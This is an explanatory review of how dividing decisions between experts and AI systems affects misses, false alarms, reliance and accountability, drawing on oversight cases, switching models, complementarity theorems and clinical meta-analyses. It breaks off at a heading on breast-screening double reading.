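# AI that advises experts and AI that decides: how the human role affects error, trust and accountability

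## What separates supporting a decision from making one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's role can range from pointing out a detail an expert might have overlooked to deciding the case without the expert. Hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies, benefits offices, insurers and armed forces all use such systems. How an organisation divides the work between person and software affects which errors go uncorrected and who is accountable for them.

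In decision support, the AI gives information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. With decision-making AI, the output takes effect without a person judging that case. A breast screening clinic, for example, might use software to mark suspicious patches on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), while a radiologist (a doctor who reads medical images) decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The software could also recommend recall, and the radiologist would accept or reject the recommendation. Both of these uses are decision support. If the software instead rated the image as normal and the clinic sent an all-clear letter without any radiologist having looked, that would be decision-making AI. The same software may fill all three roles, and researchers have tested the same AI in more than one of them.

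### Four stages of a task

The usual way to distinguish supporting a decision from making one comes from research on automation in aircraft and other machinery. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any task that a machine might do into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. In the screening clinic, the X-ray machine and the software that fetches earlier images gather information. Marking a suspicious patch is part of analysing it, recommending a recall is part of choosing, and sending the letter is acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Software that only marks images leaves the choice to the radiologist, whereas software that clears patients without a radiologist reading their images carries out all four stages.

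A ten-level scale of automation runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts entirely alone. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If a radiologist leaves her desk for an hour, a level 5 system holds the patient's result until she returns, but a level 6 system sends it once the time to veto runs out.

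A human in the loop must approve or make each decision, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A human on the loop monitors the system and can step in but does not approve each decision, a role they compare to a switch. By these definitions, a human is in the loop up to level 5 of the scale and on the loop from level 6, for as long as someone can still intervene. The same terms appeared earlier in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that deliver force only on a human command, robots whose operator can override them, and robots with the human out of the loop.

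One person can hold both positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to react. A clinic could likewise require a radiologist's signature on every recall but let all-clear letters go out unless she stops them. She would be in the loop for the patients the software flags and only on the loop for the patients it clears. Every cancer the software missed would be in the second group, whose cases nobody has to review, so a single label for the whole system would hide the part of her role that matters most for those patients.

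### Formal authority and actual influence

The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in weapons the human authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for further training. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accepts the loop metaphor for systems that keep learning from human feedback, but rejects it for the decision systems that organisations mostly use today. In everyday use, someone "in the loop" receives information but normally doesn't act on it, whereas an operator in a control loop acts on the machine. A supplier who advertises a human in the loop may be offering a person who is only kept informed or one who can control the system.

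Whoever signs a decision has formal authority over it, but may not have determined the outcome. Actual influence can be tested by asking what would have changed the result. Suppose a radiologist and a software tool both assess a patient's scan. If the opposite output from the software would have led to a different letter to the patient, the software influenced the decision. The radiologist had influence only if reaching the opposite view, when reading the scan alone, would also have made a difference.

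A required signature does not establish whether an AI supports a decision or makes it. In the scheme that Baum and Laux propose, a mandatory sign-off puts the signer in the loop, however routine it has become, because no output takes effect without it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts that scheme and adds that a sign-off given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The two claims are compatible because a person can hold a required place in the process without contributing any oversight.

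*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make while largely following a system's recommendation. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence of quasi-automation than it appears, because officers who agree with a tool nine times in ten may be deferring to it or reaching the same view by themselves. Only a record of what they would have decided unaided could show which.

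Poland's jobseeker profiling is a clearer case, because the obstacles to disagreeing with the system are visible. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm placed unemployed people in one of three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers at the employment offices could override the category. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the display made it hard to judge whether a category suited the jobseeker. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Because of these obstacles, a system labelled as decision support often made the decision in practice.

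Incentives can also discourage staff from using their power to intervene. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income to identify overpayments. Officials were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. According to the EDPS, many officials passed notices without proper review, although they understood the system well enough to override it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it. Human Rights Watch (2013) classes a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop, whatever the weapon's formal description.

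A reviewer needs fairly specific conditions to be able to disagree with a system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether the job description explicitly allows overrides, whether each shift has a maximum workload, whether operators see the reasoning and a confidence score for the output, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends testing operators periodically without the system, which would provide the comparison missing from the Durham case. Data protection law has its own test for when a decision counts as automated, which may not match these criteria.

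### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A person or an AI deciding whether a case has a condition can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is judging that the condition is absent when it is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is judging that it is present when it is absent. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the person or AI correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cases without it that they correctly clear. Prevalence is how common the condition is among the people examined.

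Take 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer, so that the prevalence is 1%. A reader, human or machine, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% would produce these results:

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 9 | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Without cancer | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 women recalled, 9 have cancer, or one in twelve. If the same reader worked in a clinic for women with symptoms, where the prevalence was 10%, there would be 90 correct recalls and 90 false alarms per 1,000 women, and a recall would be right half the time. The difference comes entirely from the prevalence, so a radiologist's experience of how often the software is right in one clinic is a poor guide to how often it will be right in another.

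Overall accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, can be misleading when a condition is rare. The reader in the table is right 90% of the time. A system that cleared every woman would be right 99% of the time but find no cancers.

### Trust, reliance and the two routes to error

Trust is a person's belief about a system, while reliance is how the person uses its output. People often rely more on systems they trust, but a radiologist with a long queue may follow software she thinks poorly of, and another may praise the software and overrule it every day. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the experimental literature, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. They found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance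 with objective metrics, and 20 of those used novices as participants, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the findings apply to experienced professionals.

Agreement with the AI is not a good measure of what a person contributes either. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will add nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For measuring a person's contribution, it is more useful to define over-reliance narrowly, as following wrong output when the person's own judgement was or would have been right, and under-reliance as rejecting right output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Under this definition, a doctor who agrees with software that missed a tumour has not over-relied on it if they would have missed the tumour anyway.

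Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to use automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: acting on a wrong output (commission) and failing to act because the system gave no prompt (omission).

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both commission and omission errors, using software that raises alerts about dangerous prescriptions. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. Participants made commission errors by acting on false alerts. They also made omission errors, failing to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software raised no alert than in a control condition without the software, presumably because they took the absence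 of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. Omission errors were somewhat more frequent than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks with interruptions, so the experiment does not establish which type is more common in general.

Omission and commission describe how a person erred, while miss and false alarm describe the result. In the prescribing experiment, errors of omission were misses and errors of commission were false alarms, but an error of commission can also lead to a miss. If software that marks suspicious patches leaves a tumour unmarked and a radiologist therefore overlooks it, she has made an error of omission. If the software explicitly recommends clearing the patient and she follows the recommendation, she has made an error of commission, but the result is the same miss. Explicit reassurance may be more dangerous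 than a missing mark. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Two tests of the human role

Whether it is worth involving a person depends on how the person and the AI together compare with each working alone. If the pair does no better than the AI alone, the person's judgement has added nothing to the accuracy of the decisions and may have reduced it. If the pair does worse than the person alone, the AI has made the expert's decisions worse.

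Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use related terms. Human augmentation means that the pair beats the person alone. Human-AI synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, means that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with an experiment that gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

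| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people did much better with the AI's help, but the pair still scored four percentage points below the AI alone. On birds, the pair did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the software, but the experiment did not test this hypothesis separately.

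The hotel-review result fits a wider pattern. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 effects in the analysis, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that doctors do better with software, but not whether the pair does better than the software alone.

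When the AI was the stronger party in the 2024 analysis's experiments, pairs did worse than the AI alone but outperformed unaided people by 0.74 standard deviations. Wilson and colleagues infer from the loss that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. But an expert who acquires a stronger AI may well decide better than before, while falling further behind what the AI could do alone. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, it may be enough for the pair to outperform the unaided person, and the comparison with the AI alone then shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a human. Experiments can also underestimate what the person contributes. Gaube and colleagues count handover, in which someone takes charge when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a form of effective oversight, but a study in which the software never breaks down cannot measure it.

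Both tests must be applied separately to misses and false alarms. In the example of the 1,000 women, a radiologist working with the software might find all 10 cancers but recall 150 healthy women, where the software alone found 9 and recalled 99. The pair would then have higher sensitivity than the software alone but lower specificity. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 51 more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy scores don't measure.

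## How misses and false alarms combine when a person and an AI both judge

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them are ill. An expert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would miss 20 ill people and raise 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy ones. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% would miss 10 and raise 990 false alarms.

A clinic that uses both an expert and an AI could do better or worse than either alone, depending partly on how often they make the same mistakes. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent given the truth. The expert is then equally likely to miss an ill person whether or not the AI finds them, and the same goes for false alarms among healthy people. Multiplying the rates gives the average number of people that both, only one or neither judges correctly. For example, the expert misses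 20 of the 100 ill people, and the AI finds 90% of those, or 18 people.

| | Ill (100) | Healthy (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 8,464.5 |
| Only the expert right | 8 | 940.5 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 445.5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 49.5 |

### Fixed rules for combining two judgements

The clinic could act if either the expert or the AI flags a person. It would then miss only the 2 ill people whom both overlook, but it would raise a false alarm for every healthy person whom either flags. Acting only when both flag a person would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the clinic would miss any ill person whom either the expert or the AI overlooks.

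| | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| AI alone | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Act if either is positive | 2 | 1,436 | 1,438 |
| Act only if both are positive | 28 | 50 | 78 |

If a missed case is likely to be fatal and the follow-up is a cheap blood test, a clinic may accept the 1,436 false alarms that come from flagging everyone whom either the expert or the AI flags. If the next step is surgery, the clinic may prefer to act only when both flag someone. Of the about 122 people whom both flag, 72 (59%) are ill, compared with 14% of those whom the expert flags when working alone.

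Requiring both the expert and the AI to judge a case positive is by far the most accurate of the four arrangements overall. It makes 78 errors, compared with 515 for the expert, so it would count as complementarity, even though it misses more ill people than either the expert or the AI alone.

### Switching to the AI's answer

In a simple model of decision support, the expert keeps her view when the AI agrees and, when it disagrees, switches to the AI's answer with a fixed probability *s*. Her misses are then the 2 that both make, plus 8*s* that she adopts from the AI, plus 18(1 − *s*) of her own that she keeps, for a total of 20 − 10*s*. The same calculation for false alarms gives 495 + 495*s*. Switching half the time would produce 15 misses and about 743 false alarms, halfway between the expert's totals and the AI's.

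If an expert switches to the AI's answer in a constant share *s* of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair's error rate is a weighted average of the expert's and the AI's. When the two agree, it makes no difference whose answer counts, so the effect is the same as using the AI's answer for a random share *s* of all cases and the expert's for the rest. This holds however much their errors overlap. Persuading experts to trust the AI more, or less, in every case therefore changes the pair's error rate but keeps it between the expert's and the AI's.

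How often the expert switches could also depend on the AI's answer. An expert who always switches when that answer is "ill" and never when it is "healthy" in effect acts if either judgment is positive. One who does the reverse acts only if both are positive. The first expert mostly trades misses for false alarms, and the second does the opposite.

To have fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either she or the AI would have alone, the expert needs to switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose she switches in 80% of disagreements when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. She then has 8 misses: 2 that she and the AI share, 2.4 that she adopts from the AI, and 3.6 of her own that she keeps. She also has about 421 false alarms. Both totals are lower than those of the expert or the AI alone.

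Two conditions determine whether a pair does better, and they follow from listing what each party gets wrong:

- The pair's errors are the shared errors, the AI errors that the expert adopts, and the expert errors that she keeps although the AI was right.
- The AI's errors are the shared errors, the AI errors that she adopts, and the AI errors that she corrects.
- The expert's own errors are the shared errors, the ones she keeps, and the ones that the AI corrects.

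Comparing the first two lines, the pair beats the AI when the AI errors that the expert corrects outnumber the correct outputs that she overrides. Comparing the first and last, the pair beats the expert when the expert errors that the AI corrects outnumber the AI errors that she adopts. In the example, the numbers are:

| | Ill people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the expert corrects | 5.6 | 658 |
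| Correct AI outputs she overrides | 3.6 | 89 |
| Expert errors the AI corrects | 14.4 | 356 |
| AI errors she adopts | 2.4 | 282 |

The pair's smallest advantage is over the expert alone on false alarms, where the pair raises 282 and she raises 356. If she followed the AI's wrong output 40% of the time instead of 30%, the pair would still miss only 9 ill people, fewer than she misses alone, but it would raise 515 false alarms, more than she raises alone.

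Experimenters can measure both switching rates by recording a person's answer before and after showing the AI output. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong corrects their answer when the AI is right, which is 80% in the example. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong, which is 70%. Neither measure includes cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start.

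Whether the pair beats the AI alone also depends on how many errors the AI leaves to correct. Suppose a new version of the AI finds 95% of ill people and the expert switches at the same rates as before. The pair's misses fall from 8 to 6, but the AI alone now makes only 5. At these switching rates, the pair misses more cases than the AI alone once the AI's sensitivity passes about 93%. The expert is as good as before at judging when the AI is wrong, but she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she might wrongly override.

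One source of selective switching is the person's own confidence. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models people as keeping their own answer when they are confident and following the AI with some probability when they are unsure. The expert in the example would switch at the rates given there if she always followed the AI when unsure, and was unsure in 80% of the disagreements in which she is wrong and 30% of those in which she is right.

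The model also assumes that an unsure person is more likely to follow the AI if it usually agrees with her when she is confident. If the AI contradicted the expert in half of the cases where she was confident, she would follow it only half the time when unsure. Her switching rates would fall to 40% and 15%, and the pair would make 14 misses, more than the AI alone. Designers can therefore face a trade-off, because training an AI to do well where people are unsure may make it disagree with them more where they are confident.

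### Shared errors

The results so far assume that the expert and the AI err independently. Suppose instead that each has the same sensitivity as before, but the expert also misses all 10 of the people whom the AI misses, perhaps because their disease barely shows on the image. Acting if either is positive then leaves 10 misses, not 2. Selective switching does no better, because the expert can't correct any of the AI's misses. With the same rates of 80% and 30%, the pair misses 12 people, two more than the AI alone.

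Parties that work separately can still share errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts a well-known case from software engineering. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A common explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone.

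In some medical images, lesions that are difficult for radiologists also seem to be difficult for AI. As evidence, Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), which tested AI on cancers that radiologists had missed. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and large language models (LLMs) were positively correlated, strongly on one benchmark and more modestly on a set of social science studies. Instructing the LLMs to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information did not reliably remove the correlation.

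Errors don't always overlap this much. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models and the experts both misjudged 20 pitches, and about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent. Only the models were right on 32 pitches and only the experts on 13, so someone who always knew whether to believe the models or the experts would have been right on 78% of pitches, compared with 63% for the models alone. A reviewer who sided with the experts in all 13 cases where only they were right would beat the models alone only by overriding the models in fewer than 13 of the 32 cases where only the models were right.

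Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts an LLM, it measure how often the model and its clinicians misdiagnose the same patients. Clinicians record their diagnosis without seeing the model's output, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators count how often both, one or neither was wrong. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%, or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit on this ratio, for example 1.2.

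An AI could pass an overall limit of this kind even if the expert could catch none of its misses, which are the errors that matter most. In the screening example, if the expert and the AI erred independently, they would share 51.5 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. If the expert also missed every case the AI missed, while false alarms stayed independent, the total would rise to 59.5, or 1.16 times as many, and the AI would still pass. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases of serious harm, which would catch this problem if it counted misses by themselves.

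The audit would also need many cases. At the error rates in their example, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published breakdown of this kind for a hospital's own cases.

A person and an AI whose judgments are independent when measured beforehand may lose that independence once they interact. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model answered either before or after the clinician. In 58 sampled cases, the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A hospital that counted the model's agreement as a second opinion would often have been counting the clinician's opinion twice. Collecting the two answers separately and then combining them avoids this, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026)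 reports that this method can be more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

### Reliance patterns in seven clinical cases

The expert's first answer, the AI's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. The last column of the table applies them to the 100 ill people in the screening example, with switching rates of 80% and 30%.

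| Expert's first answer | AI output | Final decision | Name of pattern | Ill people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 14.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 5.6 |
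| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 72 |

Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that the expert corrected her own mistake by accepting the AI's correct output, which most people would call good use of the AI.

Two rows contain zeros because the switching model assumes that the expert never changes an answer that she and the AI agree on. Under that assumption, Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when two conditions hold. In cases where the two disagree and the final decision matches the person's answer, the AI must be wrong more often than right (human correction). In cases where they disagree and the final decision matches the AI's answer, the person must be wrong more often than right (algorithmic correction). The switching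 model makes the same two comparisons, but here they apply to all cases together.

To beat both the expert and the AI, the pair only has to beat the more accurate of the two. Human correction is therefore enough when the AI is more accurate, and algorithmic correction is enough when the expert is. A more general version of the theorem allows for people who abandon an answer on which they and the AI agreed. The margin of each kind of correction must then exceed the net number of decisions lost this way.

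Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions on data from seven clinical cases. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. The accuracy figures and counts below are theirs, and the switching rates are calculated from those counts.

| Case | Accuracy: expert / AI / pair | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs overridden | Switched when AI right / wrong |
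|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% / 80% / 77% | 202 | 238 | 16% / 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% / 70% / 66% | 71 | 102 | 41% / 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% / 83% / 78% | 410 | 649 | 37% / 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% / 81% / 80% | 336 | 350 | 34% / 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% / 80% / 84% | 494 | 345 | 34% / 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% / 73% / 80% | 954 | 251 | 77% / 36% |
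| Spinal X-rays | 79% / 78% / 88% | 45 | 9 | 81% / 10% |

In the first four cases, the AI was more accurate than the experts, and the pair was less accurate than the AI alone because the clinicians overrode more correct outputs than they corrected errors. In the last three, the experts were more accurate than the AI, and the pair was more accurate than either alone. Algorithmic correction held in all seven cases, so the experts were always more accurate with the AI than without it.

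Oddly, in the spinal X-ray case, when clinicians and the AI agreed, the clinicians abandoned a correct answer 16 times and corrected a mistake only 10 times, for a net loss of 6. Clinicians and the AI together still gained nine percentage points because the two margins of correction, 36 and 33, were much larger. This was also the smallest case, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

If anything, clinicians in the four failures relied on the AI too little. They followed wrong output in only 9% to 15% of the disagreements where they had been right, but kept their own wrong answer in 59% to 84% of those where the AI had been right. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and correct fewer of its mistakes, but their counts don't support that explanation well.

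Comparing two of the endoscopy cases suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the AI was weaker for ulcerative colitis and left clinicians more errors to correct. Clinicians switched to correct output at almost the same rate for colitis and inflammatory lesions, and they followed wrong output more often for colitis. Yet only the colitis pair did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. For colitis, only the clinician was initially right in 635 decisions and only the AI in 519. For inflammatory lesions, only the clinician was initially right in 397 decisions and only the AI in 534.

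The colitis case also shows that a pair can beat both members without appropriate reliance as Campagner and colleagues define it. Their definition requires people to accept correct output more often than they reject it. Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee success either. In the screening example with the improved AI, the expert accepts most correct outputs and rejects most wrong ones, but the pair still misses more people than the AI alone.

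All seven results warrant caution. Five involved a simulated AI, and some of the differences are small. For example, the pair that assessed inflammatory lesions fell short of the AI by only 21 decisions out of 4,480. The analysis also measures only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the successful pairs reduced misses, false alarms or both.

### Limits on what a combination can guarantee

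No fixed rule for combining two judges' predictions is guaranteed to make good use of both when it is unknown how their predictions are related. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for judges who give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the people to whom a judge gives a 70% chance of illness, 70% are ill. A rule takes the probabilities from both judges and returns a yes or no, and the only requirement is that the result never be less accurate than the worse judge. The only rules that always meet this requirement defer to the same judge in every case, unless the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities does not always meet it, and neither does trusting whichever judge is more confident.

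Calibration describes each judge's record over all cases, but the rule depends on who is right when the two disagree. Suppose the AI gives 100 people a 95% chance of being ill and 95 of them are. If the expert disagrees only about the five healthy people, the AI is wrong every time they disagree, even though it is calibrated. This problem doesn't arise when a calibrated judge is completely certain, since a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 100% is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes, although few difficult diagnoses allow that degree of certainty.

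Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, which concerns only what a rule can guarantee in every possible setting. A rule can do well in a particular setting where the judges' errors are independent or where past data show when each judge is right. The screening example assumed independence, and the hospital audit that Amoei and colleagues propose would supply some of the data.

A separate theorem divides the effect of AI assistance into a benefit and a cost. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call it the complementarity gap:

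*Improvement over the person alone = value of the AI's additional information − cost of using it badly*

The value term is the most an ideal decision-maker with the expert's knowledge could gain from the AI's output. The cost term measures how far the expert's actual decisions are from that ideal. Assistance does harm when the cost term exceeds the value term. The identity holds for squared error and related measures, which suit probability estimates, so it doesn't directly apply to counts of misses and false alarms.

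The value term can be large even if neither the person nor the AI is much use alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise that chance to 83.1%. Even an accurate AI would add almost nothing if it only repeated what the doctor can see in the same X-ray.

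To study the cost term, Amin and colleagues assume that people treat the AI as an independent source even when it relies on evidence they have already used. A doctor who notices a shadow on an X-ray, and then becomes more confident because the AI has flagged the same shadow, is counting it twice. This mistake is known as correlation neglect. The model measures overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has:

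- If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions.
- Above one half, a weak AI makes the decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one helps.
- Above a higher threshold, the pair never beats both members, and the best choice is whichever of them is stronger.

The higher threshold depends on how much the expert's own evidence adds to what was already known. If the two are equally informative, the threshold is three quarters. In that case, with an overlap of about two thirds, the pair does best only when the AI's evidence is roughly 0.7 to 1.1 times as precise as the expert's. A weaker AI misleads the expert, and a stronger one would do better alone.

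Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This conclusion assumes correlation neglect. In the same model, an expert who knew exactly how her evidence overlapped with the AI's would always add something. The paper does not measure this overlap in real workplaces, so its thresholds are better evidence that these regimes exist than of where any particular clinic falls.

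### What the meta-analyses find

Under the switching model, complementarity should be easier to achieve when the person is stronger than the AI, because a weaker AI leaves more errors to correct. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this. When people outperformed the AI, pairs did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A constant switching rate couldn't have produced the gain, so people in at least some of these experiments probably switched selectively.

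People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, so the switching model describes most of them reasonably well. It fits less well when people write or design something, because they can use part of what the AI produces. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required choosing between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, but with only 34 results, the gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

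The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same overall pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 54 experiments, pairs did worse than their better member by an estimated 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the eight outliers. As in the 2024 analysis, people gained more from the AI when it was the stronger of the two. Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but these experiments may have differed in other ways.

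Both averages hide large differences between experiments, and they combine measures such as accuracy, speed and quality, so they can't show whether a typical pair has fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both. Reviews of medical studies are more useful for that, but many of the studies they cover lack a comparison with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 36 of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI performed by itself.

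*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools results for clinicians with and without AI, but not for the AI alone. Across 23 studies, clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. Misses and false alarms both seem to have fallen, although the improvement in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

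For fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports all three:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | 83% | 93% | 7 |
| AI alone | 89% | 92% | 29 |
| Readers with AI | 88% | 93% | 3 |

Readers with AI missed fewer fractures than unaided readers and did about as well as the AI alone. But the three rows come from different sets of studies, so a difference of one percentage point between them means little.

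Two broader reviews of clinical research agree that it is easier for AI to help clinicians than for the pair to outperform both the clinician and the AI working alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a summary posted on a health information forum, covers 52 clinical studies and reports that pairs rarely outperformed both the clinician and the AI. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged the case first. Recording an independent judgement first, as has been proposed, protects against shared errors but may therefore reduce how much clinicians gain from the AI.

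The experiments may underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, human–AI pairs beat the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.12 standard deviations, whereas pairs without it fell short by 0.17, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

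The difference between pairs with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its output. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member alone by 0.31 standard deviations. Pairs given both did better by 0.30, though that estimate rests on only 24 results. Feedback may let people check whether a persuasive explanation was correct. However, none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

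## Breast screening: the same AI in different roles

Breast screening comes closest to a controlled comparison of AI in different roles. Programmes collect similar images from large numbers of women, and later diagnoses show who had cancer. Researchers have also tested the same commercial software in several roles, sometimes on the same scans. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because programmes invite different age groups and some recall women much more readily than others.

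### Double reading and arbitration

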